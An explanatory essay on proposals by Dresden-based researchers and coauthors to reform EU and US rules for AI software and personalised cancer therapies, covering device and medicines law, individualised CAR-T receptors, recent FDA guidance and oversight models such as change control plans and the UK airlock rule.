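# Regulating AI in precision oncology: the proposals of Gilbert, Kather, Derraz and coauthors

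## The Dresden centre and the laws its authors want changed

In precision oncology, doctors choose, dose or even manufacture a cancer treatment to fit one patient and one tumour. Artificial intelligence (AI) software has begun to suggest drug combinations, adapt doses to side effects and, so far only in preclinical research, help design engineered immune cells. In *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, ten researchers from Dresden, Leipzig, Marburg and Paris call the present rules in the European Union (EU) and the United States "a de facto blocker to AI-based personalised medicine" (Derraz, Breda and colleagues, 2024). They object that approval presupposes a finished product with one fixed use, while the new treatments change with the patient's data. A therapy shaped around a patient's tumour may come late or not at all if no route to approval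 fits it, but the same routes also keep out treatments that do not work and software that picks the wrong dose.

### The centre and the authors

Much of the argument comes from the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health (EKFZ) at Dresden's technical university, TU Dresden. The centre opened in September 2019 with about 40 million euros over ten years from the Else Kröner-Fresenius Foundation, a non-profit funder of medical research, according to TU Dresden's *Unique at a Medical Faculty in Germany* (2022). Its Regulatory Affairs Office helps project teams turn ideas into marketable medical products, so the people at the centre who write about approval work alongside colleagues who need it for their products.

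Stephen Gilbert, the last author of the 2024 paper, has been the centre's professor of medical device regulatory science since early 2022. He previously worked in industry, spending two years in the regulatory department of the implant maker Biotronik and then almost three as director of clinical evaluation at Ada Health, a medical AI company in Berlin. Jakob Kather has worked as a senior physician in medical oncology at Dresden's university hospital, according to *Jakob Kather*, a profile from the European Society for Medical Oncology. He has held the Dresden chair of clinical AI since 2022 and works mainly on cancers of the digestive system. He moved to Heidelberg in October 2026 but remains affiliated with the centre, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Prof. Jakob N. Kather*. In 2024 Gilbert and Kather also wrote a comment in *Nature Reviews Cancer* on AI models with no single fixed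 use.

Bouchra Derraz, first author of the longer paper, belongs to a research group on health law and economics at Université Paris-Saclay and to ProductLife Group, which TU Dresden's *Artificial intelligence in personalized cancer medicine* (2024) describes as a life science consulting company.

The two Dresden professors have ties to companies that these rules affect. Both declared their interests in October 2026 in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026). Gilbert declared share options in Ada Health and past or present consulting for a dozen companies, the European Commission and Saudi Arabia's Food and Drug Authority. Kather declared shares in the German companies StratifAI, Synagen and Ignition Lab, consulting for four firms including AstraZeneca, an institutional research grant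 from GSK, and honoraria from drug makers such as Bayer, Roche and Pfizer. Their interests in January 2024 may have been different, though Gilbert already held Ada Health options in 2023.

Makers of medical software and cancer drugs stand to gain from quicker approval. Despite this interest, anyone can check the legal analysis against the statutes, but the claims about delay need evidence from people without such a stake. The 2024 paper is weak on this point because Derraz and colleagues support its opening claim of an approval bottleneck in precision cancer therapy with a report from EFPIA, the trade association of the European drug industry. They do concede that patients may be unfair when they blame regulators for holding back life-saving therapies.

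### Medicines law and device law

Medicines law covers drugs and treatments made from cells or genes. Device law covers instruments, implants, diagnostic tests, and software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. Under both, approval depends on the benefit-risk ratio, which compares expected benefit with expected harm.

A hospital that used CAR-T therapy together with an AI model that predicts dangerous reactions to it would be using both a medicine and a device. In CAR-T therapy, doctors collect T cells, a type of immune cell, usually from the patient's own blood. A laboratory engineers the cells to carry a receptor that recognises the cancer, and doctors then infuse them into the patient. The reactions include cytokine release syndrome, an overreaction of the immune system, and researchers have proposed AI models that predict the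 risk for each patient.

The EU regulates the CAR-T cells and the software separately. The cells are advanced therapy medicinal products (ATMPs), the EU category for medicines based on genes, cells or tissues, and they need approval through the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The software needs certification from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to certify medical devices above the lowest risk class. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both.

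The split already causes problems without AI. A companion diagnostic is a test that a doctor must run before prescribing a particular drug. The FDA assesses both the drug and the test, so it can coordinate their approvals. In the EU, separate regulators handle drugs and devices, and Derraz and colleagues report that these regulators often cannot agree. Some products, such as certain dosing apps, could fall under either law, so each country's authority decides case by case whether they are medicines or devices.

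Both systems have provisions for products that combine a drug with a device, but the authors consider them inadequate for treatments in which patient data, software and dosing keep influencing one another. Even the FDA applies different rules to the cells and to the software, though it has the advantage that one organisation can resolve the conflicts.

### Intended purpose, risk classes and changes after approval

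Device law is based on the intended purpose, which is the use that a manufacturer declares for a device and for which the device is tested and approved. The declaration first determines whether a program is a device. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) explain in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* that software that allocates a hospital's beds and staff is usually not a device, but software that reads its patients' records to detect a disease is.

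The intended purpose also largely determines the risk class. The EU has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) and the US has three. Scrutiny rises with the class. A program that follows one patient's blood-pressure waveform and warns of a coming drop would probably fall into class IIa or IIb in the EU and class II in the US. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific suggestions about diagnosis or treatment. In the EU, it always counts as a device of at least moderate risk, and the AI Act adds further duties. In the US, some CDS does not count as a device and needs no approval.

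After approval, EU device law lets a manufacturer handle small software changes within its quality management system, its documented procedures for designing and checking products. For a substantial change, such as one that affects the device's intended purpose or safety, the manufacturer must go back to the notified body. This is sensible because the evidence behind the certificate comes from one version of the product. Suppose a company retrains a program that looks for polyps in the bowel, using images from new hospitals. The program might become more accurate on average but worse at finding flat polyps, and nobody would know until someone tested it again.

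Gilbert's group considers the arrangement too rigid for AI. Algorithms can change within months, weeks or days, while it is taking longer to get a device from first idea to approval, according to EKFZ for Digital Health. In a 2023 interview with ICU Management & Practice, Gilbert attributed the mismatch to lawmakers having developed the rules mainly around implants, without AI or modern software practice in mind. Derraz and colleagues noted in 2024 that EU device legislation and its guidance did not mention AI.

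Still, regulators have been able to fit a good deal of AI into the old categories. In their intensive-care paper, Freyer and colleagues, including Gilbert, report that the US had approved 1,016 AI-enabled devices by May 2025, and they describe the route to market for narrow, fixed programs as clear. The objection to device law therefore concerns only programs that have many uses or keep changing, and treatments that depend on such programs.

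### A colorectal cancer patient and a generalist model

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Since the prompt can be almost anything, the same LLM can summarise a patient's record, draft a letter to the family doctor or propose a diagnosis. A generalist medical AI (GMAI) model handles many kinds of medical data and many tasks, including tasks it was not specifically trained for.

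TU Dresden's *Cancer treatment* (2024) reports Gilbert and Kather's example of a patient with colorectal cancer. A single GMAI model could interpret the patient's endoscopy video, pathology slides of the tumour tissue and electronic health record. With narrow AI, this would take three separate products. One might mark suspicious spots in the lining of the bowel, another might grade the tissue and a third might search the doctors' notes. Each would have its own intended purpose and test results, and the oncologist would put the findings together.

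A GMAI model could also combine the information itself. The oncologist could ask it something the manufacturer had not listed as a use, such as whether bleeding three years earlier should change the reading of the slides, and there would be no declared use against which to test the answer. The manufacturer could add new uses one at a time, but each would require another round of quality management and regulatory procedures. Testing everything in advance would not work either, because such models have, as Derraz and colleagues put it, a near infinite range of inputs and outputs, and they can invent data.

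Gilbert and Kather see three options for policy-makers: radically adapt the regulatory frameworks, block generalist models, or confine them to narrow uses. Their example shows why a fixed intended purpose suits a generalist model poorly. But the benefit-risk ratio depends on whether patients would do better if one model analysed all three kinds of data, which the example does not show.

### Regulatory science and the call for European centres

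Working out how to test a model like this is a task for regulatory science, the research into how regulators should assess products, monitor them in use and find out whether their own rules work. In 2023 Gilbert, Anderson and Daumer wrote that the field has a critical role in solving the problems that digital health poses for regulation. In *Regulatory science research*, a European Commission presentation, Dyląg (2025) listed a "need for better regulatory evaluation methodology of AI".

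The Dresden authors complain both of laws that fit badly and of regulators without enough staff or expertise, which are separate problems. Derraz and colleagues discuss the long waits for cell and gene therapies, citing among other sources a news report about thousands of such products inundating the FDA's reviewers. Better-drafted laws would not by themselves shorten that queue. AI adds to the work, since more than 100 of the applications the FDA received in 2021 involved it in some way.

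Anett Schönfelder of the Dresden centre, Gilbert and five coauthors published a proposal for Europe in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's summary, *Europe needs stronger regulatory science for medical AI and MedTech*, they argue that too many bodies share responsibility for medical devices. The European Commission, the Medical Device Coordination Group (a committee of national representatives), national authorities, notified bodies and expert panels all have a role, and no central structure is in charge of strategy. As a result, manufacturers find it hard to predict how an assessment will go, especially for AI, and regulators may not get scientific advice in time.

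The authors want the EU to set up Centres of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs) under academic leadership. Researchers there would look for emerging risks, produce evidence before regulators need it, train people and develop practical tools for assessing devices. Such centres can study subjects such as synthetic data and generative AI in diagnostics. The model comes from the United States, where the FDA established its first CERSIs more than a decade ago, and the United Kingdom has recently started its own programme. In both countries, regulators work on shared questions with academics and companies.

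The plan's weak point is that European CERSIs would not replace regulators or make binding decisions. A centre could develop an excellent test for generalist models that no notified body uses. Schönfelder and her coauthors recognise this danger and ask for clearly defined links to the EU institutions, without which the centres' findings might never reach official guidance. They also accept that the centres would leave some structural faults in place. University groups like Gilbert's would be obvious candidates to run the centres.

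The Biomedical Alliance, a European association of medical and research societies, regards coordination within a single European agency as an absolute priority for devices, according to Citeline's *Commission Needs To Prioritize Devices Agency Above All Else*, and its representative Tom Melvin has pressed the Commission on the pivotal role the EMA could play. If the EMA took on that role, it would handle both cell therapies and the software used alongside them, much as the FDA does, but the EU would first have to rewrite its device law.

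## Cancer therapies designed or adjusted by AI

Derraz and colleagues describe five kinds of product that use a patient's data to choose, adjust or design a cancer treatment. In 2024, these ranged from little more than research ideas to products already reaching clinics.

### Five kinds of product

| Product | Data in | What comes out | State in 2024 | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support (CDS) | Clinical and physiological data | A suggested diagnosis or treatment, such as a drug combination | Some in early use, some well advanced towards approval | Always a device in the EU; LLMs fall outside the US exemption |
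| Precision diagnostics | Tissue, blood, genetic markers, images | Who will probably benefit from a drug, or suffer serious side effects | Some in early use, some well advanced towards approval | Separate EU regulators for drug and test |
| Drug companion apps | Side effects that patients report or sensors detect | Advice, alerts or a new dose | Some in late development | No clear guidance on adaptive dosing |
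| Personalised ATMPs | Tumour mutations and other molecular data | Cells with a receptor made for one patient | Disputed (see below) | Manufacturing rules for a fixed product |
| Digital twins | Near-real-time clinical and physiological data | Simulated treatments, possibly automatic dosing | Largely theoretical | Intended purpose declared in advance |

Companies were already offering decision-support chatbots on the EU market that claimed to give patients medical advice. Derraz and colleagues consider this practice probably illegal.

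Precision diagnostics include companion tests and complementary tests, which give the doctor optional extra information. Most of these tests measure a chemical or genetic marker. If AI software only measures an established marker on a tissue slide, the existing rules can cover it. A generalist model might combine features of the slide, scan and patient record that no pathologist uses as markers. Its manufacturer would struggle to explain the result as fully as the rules proposed at the time required.

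The first companion apps were mostly diaries. Some later ones adjusted doses based on side effects, but they stayed in clinical trials because they made extra work for staff and nobody reimbursed them. Diabetes care is ahead, with FDA-approved apps that suggest the next insulin dose. The authors attribute oncology's lag to the greater danger of the disease and of a wrong dose.

The 2024 paper is inconsistent about how far personalised ATMPs have progressed. Its table puts some approaches in late development and clinical validation, its text calls them an emerging concept, and its abstract describes personalised receptor design as preclinical. For receptors designed by AI, it is safest to follow the abstract and treat them as preclinical.

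A digital twin is a continuously updated model of one patient, on which doctors could try out treatments before giving them. A manufacturer cannot declare one specific use for a twin that can simulate anything.

### The lung cancer trial

In discussing digital tools that adapt cancer care, Derraz and colleagues cite a French randomised trial that Denis and coauthors published in 2019. According to the review *Remote Oncology Care*, five centres enrolled 133 patients who had lung cancer of stage IIA or higher and had recently finished a treatment. One group had routine follow-up. The other also filled in a weekly online questionnaire on 13 symptoms, and the software alerted the care team whenever a symptom crossed a preset threshold or worsened by a set amount. The oncologist then phoned the patient and arranged an extra visit.

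After two years of follow-up, median survival was 22.5 months with monitoring and 14.9 months without. The hazard ratio was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.96), so monitored patients died at about 59% of the control group's rate. Ten control patients who had not relapsed switched to monitoring during the trial. *A narrative review of current evidence supporting the implementation of electronic patient-reported outcome measures* reports that counting these patients only up to the switch lowers the control group's median to 13.5 months and the hazard ratio to 0.50. Monitored patients probably lived longer because doctors caught relapses while patients could still tolerate treatment. At relapse, 75.9% of monitored patients were in good general condition, compared with 32.5% of control patients.

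A single trial of this size leaves it uncertain how large the benefit is, but another randomised trial also found a benefit. In patients with metastatic cancer at one centre, median survival was 31.2 months with symptom reporting and 26.0 months with usual care, according to *Digital health for optimal supportive care in oncology*.

Derraz and colleagues count the French tool's fixed thresholds as a simple form of AI, but the software was not trained on data and did not choose drugs or doses. The trial provides good evidence for asking patients about their symptoms every week and acting on the answers, but very little evidence about machine learning in cancer treatment.

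### A CAR-T receptor for one patient

The fourth kind of product is the hardest to regulate under existing law. For example, a hospital might want to make a CAR-T therapy for a single patient whose tumour has stopped responding to standard drugs.

First, a laboratory sequences DNA from the tumour and from healthy tissue, and software lists the mutations. Some mutations change a protein so that tumour cells display a fragment, called a neoantigen, that healthy cells lack. An AI model ranks these fragments by how likely T cells are to recognise them, and the hospital targets the top-ranked one. Device law fits this step fairly well because the software analyses patient data for a medical purpose, and its maker can test a fixed version on tumours from many patients.

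A second model then designs a receptor that should bind the target. Its output is the design of a medicine, so assessing the software as a device is no longer enough. That assessment could establish that the software usually produces receptors that bind, but not that this one is safe for the patient's heart or lungs. Medicines law deals with the finished cells. In ordinary drug development, it hardly matters how a company found its molecule, because years of trials then test it. This receptor will have no later trials, because only one patient will ever receive it. Derraz and colleagues note that the FDA and the EMA accepted in discussion papers that AI may design variants of a product, but did not consider a receptor designed for an individual.

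Ordinary CAR-T therapy is already personal in that each batch starts from one patient's cells. But the receptor stays the same, so the manufacturer can validate its process over many batches and compare the results. If the receptor is new each time, there is only one batch with that receptor. Checks for contamination and for the number of working cells still apply, but a rule that assumes repeated production of one fixed product does not.

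After the infusion, the hospital might use another AI model to predict cytokine release syndrome. This model is also a medical device, but its maker will have trained it on patients with standard receptors, so its predictions may be wrong for patients with a new one. If those predictions also determine the next dose of cells, a software error could lead doctors to give the wrong dose of the medicine.

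Derraz and colleagues list seven regulatory problems, and this patient could run into all of them:

- **Out-datedness:** the rules lag behind the technology, as with the discussion papers that did not foresee a receptor for one person.
- **Over-extension:** regulators stretch old rules over new products without adapting them enough, for example from physical devices to software, or here from mass-produced medicines to a single batch.
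- **Fragmentation:** in the EU, one body assesses the software and another the cells, although the hospital can only use them together.
- **Contradiction:** laws for one sector, such as device law, overlap with general laws such as the AI Act but set different requirements and have different enforcers.
- **Divergence:** countries differ, so a program that advises on the patient's other drugs might need certification in Dresden and none in Boston.
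- **Complexity:** the laws and guidance are badly written, or the first five problems remain unsolved.
- **Over- or under-stringency:** the requirements are out of proportion to the benefits and risks, or to what society wants. A large trial for every receptor would be impossible, but a certificate for the design software alone would let an untested receptor into a patient.

The faults on this list overlap, since the complexity comes partly from the others. The authors expect careful updates to fix the first two. They doubt that the EU will merge its regulatory bodies, so they recommend better communication between them. Even a single agency would have to decide what evidence to require for a method of designing receptors, which is the harder question for this patient.

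### The benefit-risk ratio and the single patient

Regulators approve a therapy based on its benefit-risk ratio across a whole population. Derraz and colleagues report that some experts no longer find this ratio meaningful for CAR-T therapies, because so much depends on the patient's own physiology. Derraz and colleagues themselves write that the population ratio is of limited value to an oncologist treating one patient, and that the AI's confidence in its prediction may be more useful.

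In an invented example, a drug helps 40 of 100 patients and harms 10, a ratio of four to one. AI software sorts these patients into two groups of 50 before treatment. The drug helps 35 and harms 5 in the first group, a ratio of seven to one, but helps 5 and harms 5 in the second, so the overall ratio describes neither group. Doctors who knew this might treat only the first group, which would spare five patients harm but deny five others a benefit.

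But seven to one is also a population ratio, for a population of 50. The example is a good argument against averaging over everyone, but not against using the ratio, and it holds only if the sorting works. Developers can nearly always find a split that looks impressive in the data they used to find it. To show that the sorting works, they would have to freeze the model, use it to sort new patients before treatment, and then count the outcomes.

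They would also need a comparison group. Nobody can see directly that a drug helped a particular person, and the 35 patients counted as successes in the first group might have had milder disease and done well anyway. A trial would have to randomly assign patients within each group to the drug or to usual care. It would also have to be larger than the example. When 5 of 50 patients suffer harm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, so the equal harm in the two groups could be due to chance.

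The AI's confidence needs the same kind of check. A predicted 70% chance of benefit is accurate only if about 70 of every 100 patients with that prediction benefit. Population evidence is therefore still necessary, though it may be about the prediction method rather than a single drug. In the CAR-T patient's case, researchers could study many patients with different receptors and count how often the method's receptors shrink tumours and how often they attack healthy tissue.

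### N-of-1 trials, senior oncologists and tumour boards

Other researchers have proposed N-of-1 trials, each conducted on a single patient, and Derraz and colleagues call them feasible. Usually, the patient alternates between a treatment and a comparison, and doctors measure benefits and side effects in each period. This could work well for an app that adjusts a dose to reduce nausea. It would work poorly for CAR-T therapy, because the cells can multiply and persist for years, so the patient cannot return to the starting point. An advancing cancer would also keep changing in the meantime. Doctors could only give one treatment and take careful measurements before and after it, which is closer to a good case report than to a controlled trial.

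The authors leave open several questions about these trials: how much evidence doctors need before giving one person a new therapy, how to combine human and AI opinions in that decision, and how far a result in one patient applies to the method as a whole.

Under a strict reading of the current rules, a developer must prove a positive benefit-risk ratio for every subset of patients, every use and every indication, which would be very hard for a generalist or personalised system. Derraz and colleagues would let doctors use AI advice that rests on imperfect evidence, but would place it low in the chain of referral, so that highly experienced oncologists make the risky decisions. They also suggest that AI could advise a tumour board, where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. It might even have a seat on the board, provided that humans make the final decision.

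Referring risky cases to a senior doctor is sensible where the specialists know the options. If the software proposes combining two familiar drugs, someone on the board may remember how an earlier patient responded to both. Nobody has such experience with a newly designed receptor, and a senior oncologist cannot tell from its sequence whether it will bind to healthy tissue. Referral also depends on someone noticing the risk. If the software selects the risky cases, those it misses never reach the senior doctor. The EMA was more cautious in its 2023 draft paper on AI. According to Derraz and colleagues, it treated all medicines-related uses of AI in precision oncology as high risk and asked for a fallback treatment in case the technology fails.

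The authors also recognise that companies could abuse their argument. They write that "personalisation must never be allowed to be a false claim" that lets manufacturers avoid thorough evaluation of a therapy whose design and delivery are largely the same across large groups of patients. By that standard, an ordinary CAR-T product that uses one receptor for all patients would not count as personalised, even though it is made from each patient's own cells.

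### A randomised trial of an individualised therapy

In October 2026 Merck and Moderna released detailed results for intismeran autogene, an mRNA therapy for melanoma, a skin cancer. The treatment differs for each patient because an algorithm selects neoantigens from the mutations in the patient's tumour. The mRNA causes the body to produce these neoantigens so that T cells learn to attack cells that carry them.

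The phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, compared intismeran plus the immunotherapy pembrolizumab with pembrolizumab alone in patients after surgeons had completely removed their stage IIB to IV melanoma (Steinzor, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, 2026). The trial assigned 1,137 patients two to one (Space Daily, *Merck and Moderna's individualised mRNA melanoma vaccine just won a Phase 3*, 2026). After two years, an estimated 82.2% of the combination group were alive without a recurrence, against 70.0% of those given pembrolizumab alone, so intismeran had prevented a recurrence or death in roughly one in eight patients who received it. The hazard ratio was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.75 (EconoTimes, *INTerpath-001 Results Show 42% Lower Risk of Melanoma Recurrence or Death*, 2026). ESMO's *First positive phase III trial data for an individualised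 mRNA-based neoantigen therapy* (2026) describes the result as the first of its kind.

This result counts against the view that population evidence no longer suits individualised treatments. The investigators tested the whole procedure, from sequencing to injection, and obtained an average effect that regulators and patients can use. An oncologist cannot tell from it which patients will benefit. It also does not show that the algorithm chose the best neoantigens, because no group received a vaccine with targets chosen another way. The figures combine recurrence and death, so they do not establish how much longer patients live.

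The melanoma result supports AI-designed receptors only indirectly. Both approaches depend on software finding a useful target. But intismeran stimulates T cells that the patient already has, whereas the hospital in the CAR-T case would give those cells a new receptor that could bind to the wrong tissue. A good safety record for the vaccine would not show that the receptor is safe.

### The FDA's drafts on individualised therapies

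In February 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, non-binding draft guidance for therapies with so few patients that a randomised trial is not feasible. The guidance specifically discusses genome editing and RNA-based therapies, and the FDA says the general concepts may apply to other individualised treatments.

Developers must identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that the therapy acts on it or on a closely connected biological process. They need good data on how the disease develops without treatment and confirmation that the drug or edit reached its target. For traditional approval, they must also show better clinical outcomes, a better course of disease, or a change in a biomarker known to predict clinical benefit. The FDA expects small samples but wants results strong enough to rule out chance.

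The legal standard for approval stays the same. A developer still needs substantial evidence of effectiveness, which the law firm Ropes & Gray explains as at least one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation plus confirmatory evidence. But under the draft, the first study in humans may serve as the main evidence, and researchers may in some cases compare patients with their own condition before treatment, if they know well enough how the untreated disease progresses. The draft doesn't obviously ease manufacturing requirements, since the FDA wants a validated process and stability data from every batch. Ropes & Gray also point out that the agency had recently turned down several rare-disease therapies with this kind of evidence and asked for randomised trials, so its reviewers may be stricter than the draft suggests.

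The FDA's announcement does not mention cancer, but Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting director of the agency's drug centre, said that the framework "could really apply to any diseases, even common", if they meet the criteria. Many cancers would have trouble meeting them. An inherited disease may come from one faulty gene that gene editing can correct, whereas a tumour usually has many mutations and acquires more. The neoantigen in the CAR-T case might only help T cells find the tumour and play no part in its growth. Untreated patients are also a poor comparison where effective drugs exist. INTerpath-001 shows that a randomised trial of an individualised therapy is feasible, at least in melanoma.

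A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October and comes closer to approving a method. It covers diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene, according to *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, an article from the Michigan industry association MichBio. The developer sets boundaries in advance for the parts of the treatment that may vary, such as the guide RNA that directs the editor to a patient's mutation. A new version within those boundaries counts as a manufacturing change and may not need its own clinical trial. The developer must still test each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits, and must get the FDA's approval before widening the boundaries.

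An equivalent for CAR-T therapy might fix most of the receptor, let AI vary only the part that binds the target, and require a laboratory test of every version against healthy tissue. The October draft does not cover CAR-T cells. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance* reports that companies have asked the FDA to extend a related draft, on the use of prior knowledge in genome editing, to other cell and gene therapies.

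## Oversight models for AI that guides treatment

The FDA's drafts on individualised therapies concern the medicine. Derraz and colleagues discuss six models for overseeing the software that helps to choose or dose it. Regulators or other researchers had already proposed five of them, to which Derraz and colleagues mostly add conditions or call for more ambitious versions. The sixth, in which two AI systems advise on the same case, is their own. They would like regulators to consult on such ideas, estimate their effects beforehand and try them in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting with relaxed requirements.

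### Decision support without device approval

Derraz and colleagues see a paradox in EU law. A doctor may look up a treatment with an ordinary search engine, which is not regulated as a medical device, but a program that finds better-suited information must meet strict requirements on design, quality management and later changes. The US avoids this by giving some decision support software "non-device status".

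The authors doubted that the EU would copy this soon, and expected a delay of several years if it waited for American evidence. They preferred that it immediately grant non-device status to software that meets the FDA's criteria, provided that developers and hospitals publish data on its performance in use. The first attempts at measurement would probably be poor. Outside researchers would then publicly expose the faults, and regulators would impose device status on developers who did not genuinely take part.

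The US criteria come from the 21st Century Cures Act, and software has to meet all four. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

In January 2026 the FDA published a new interpretation of these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 version added conditions missing from the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*,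 call unusual for changes of this size.

Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements that legally apply. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. An article in the National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. That judgment would often be difficult in oncology, where specialists may disagree about which drug to use after the standard treatment has failed.

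The FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The agency expects this bias to be stronger when decisions are urgent, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still counts as a device. On 29 January the FDA corrected its 6 January guidance, deleting references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. This makes little practical difference because such software still does not meet the fourth criterion.

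For precision oncology, the most restrictive criterion for exemption is that the software must not analyse images or signals, since the FDA counts genetic sequences as signal patterns. A program can be exempt if an oncologist types in the result of an authorised test for EGFR mutations and the program lists the approved lung cancer drugs for that result. But a program that reads the variant file from the sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs is a device. A program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching clinical studies can also be exempt, as long as it gives the oncologist the full study reports and explains the ranking. Software that plans radiotherapy from scans cannot be exempt, and neither could Gilbert and Kather's generalist model, which reads endoscopy video and pathology slides. The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients, such as companion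 apps that tell them to change a dose.

Derraz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that LLMs could not have non-device status. The 2026 guidance does not exclude LLMs as a category from that status, and it lists AI among the techniques that a developer should describe to users. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories to reach clinics without FDA vetting.

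Gilbert, Kather, Derraz and coauthors have two main worries about oversight. Some tools will work alone and call a doctor only for difficult cases, so the AI must identify the cases it cannot handle, which they consider current AI bad at. Other tools will give doctors information, such as a summary of the patient's history. A short summary may omit the important symptom, while a long one may bury it or prompt needless tests. Researchers could study both problems, but much of the data will belong to companies that are free to withhold it.

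The publication condition that Derraz and colleagues propose would solve the data access problem but only part of the safety problem. Suppose a chatbot questions 1,000 cancer patients and refers 50 of them to a doctor as urgent. Its records would show how many of the 50 really were urgent, but not how many urgent cases it missed among the other 950, unless someone followed up those patients too. Routine monitoring also does not provide the controlled comparison needed to find the best length for a summary.

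Many hospitals could not meet the condition. Most lack the infrastructure or resources to assess AI tools rigorously, as the health law scholar Michelle Mello told Stanford University (2025).

The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies, but it has not adopted the condition that non-device status depend on published data from use. Since the criteria for that status are in the statute, Congress would probably have to add a new one. The law allows the US health secretary to remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but a developer's refusal to publish data would not be enough.

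### Software that changes after approval

Approval covers only the tested version of a program, so Derraz and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to market a medical AI system that learns continuously from its patients. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it approves together with the device. The plan lists changes the manufacturer may make later without a new approval.

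A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for a program that detects bowel polyps might let the company retrain the model every three months on images from new hospitals. The plan would describe the retraining method and the test, and set a minimum detection rate for flat polyps. The company could release a retrained version straight to hospitals, provided it passed the test.

The authors welcome this flexibility but say that it falls short of what the FDA first described. A PCCP speeds up planned updates but does not permit continuous learning, because the manufacturer must still take each changed model through ordinary design control, justifying the change and verifying the result. That is feasible for four updates a year, but a model that learned from every colonoscopy would become a new version after each patient, and nobody could document and verify it before the next patient.

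Derraz and colleagues want both the US and the EU to permit AI devices that keep changing while in use, with well-designed public monitoring of their performance. They would not give such freedom to the most safety-critical systems, such as radiotherapy planning. Monitoring could work quite well for software that detects polyps, because a pathologist soon examines the tissue that the doctor removes, although those results would not include polyps that both the doctor and the software missed. It would work much worse for software that chooses cancer drugs. The melanoma trial of intismeran measured recurrence after two years, and a model that changed every week would go through about 100 versions in that time, so the version used for the first patients would be replaced long before doctors knew how those patients had fared.

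Other researchers think the FDA demands too little. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Federico and Trotsyuk warn that models can become unsafe or biased as developers fine-tune them on new data. They want the FDA's guidelines on machine learning in devices to be mandatory and more specific. Their concern supports keeping the verification step that Derraz and colleagues find too restrictive.

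By March 2026, predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) were an established part of the US system, and the UK's regulator intended to introduce them, according to Freyer and colleagues. EU device law had no explicit equivalent, but the EU's AI Act lets manufacturers of continuously learning systems specify changes in advance so that those changes do not trigger a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues think PCCPs may be insufficient for highly adaptive models.

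### The airlock rule and the AI Airlock

New kinds of device are often harder to get approved than copies of old ones. The manufacturer cannot point to a similar approved device, and few bodies can assess the new device. Regulators have tried faster reviews, and vouchers that a company can use to speed up the review of another of its products.

The UK proposed an "airlock classification rule", which would let a medium-risk device onto the market early and temporarily. Regulators would monitor it as closely as a high-risk device until they understood its risks well enough to give it a permanent class. For example, a company with a new program for adjusting chemotherapy doses could start selling it to hospitals, but would have to report on its use in far more detail than usual.

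Derraz and colleagues support the idea and suggest that regulators and companies pay for it jointly. Sharing the cost would help a small company that could not afford the monitoring, but it would also give the regulator a financial stake in a product it might have to withdraw. Early use reveals common harms much sooner than rare ones. Even if none of the first 300 patients suffered a serious dosing error, the true rate could be about 1%. The regulator would need to decide in advance how many patients were enough, or the temporary status could continue indefinitely.

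The UK's later AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with developers to test new AI devices and ways of regulating them. Despite its name, it is separate from the classification rule, which would put devices on the market rather than test them in a controlled setting. Its existence therefore does not mean that the UK has adopted the rule. The AI Airlock was in its second phase when Freyer and colleagues described it in March 2026.

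The EU may also get a fast route. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law would introduce pathways for breakthrough devices and relax the classification of some others, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

### Independent test platforms

For all but the lowest-risk devices, approval depends mainly on experts reading a technical file compiled by the manufacturer. Derraz and colleagues consider this necessary for the riskiest devices but slow for the rest. The EU already has a shortcut for intermediate classes. Assessors examine one sample device in detail and certify the company's quality system, and the company can then assess its other devices itself. The FDA piloted precertification but had not introduced it generally by 2024.

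A reference laboratory or an online platform could instead run the software on cases that the manufacturer has never seen. It could repeat the test after each update, or every year, to check whether performance has drifted. This would suit a program that grades tumour tissue, since the laboratory could compare the program's grades with those of several pathologists.

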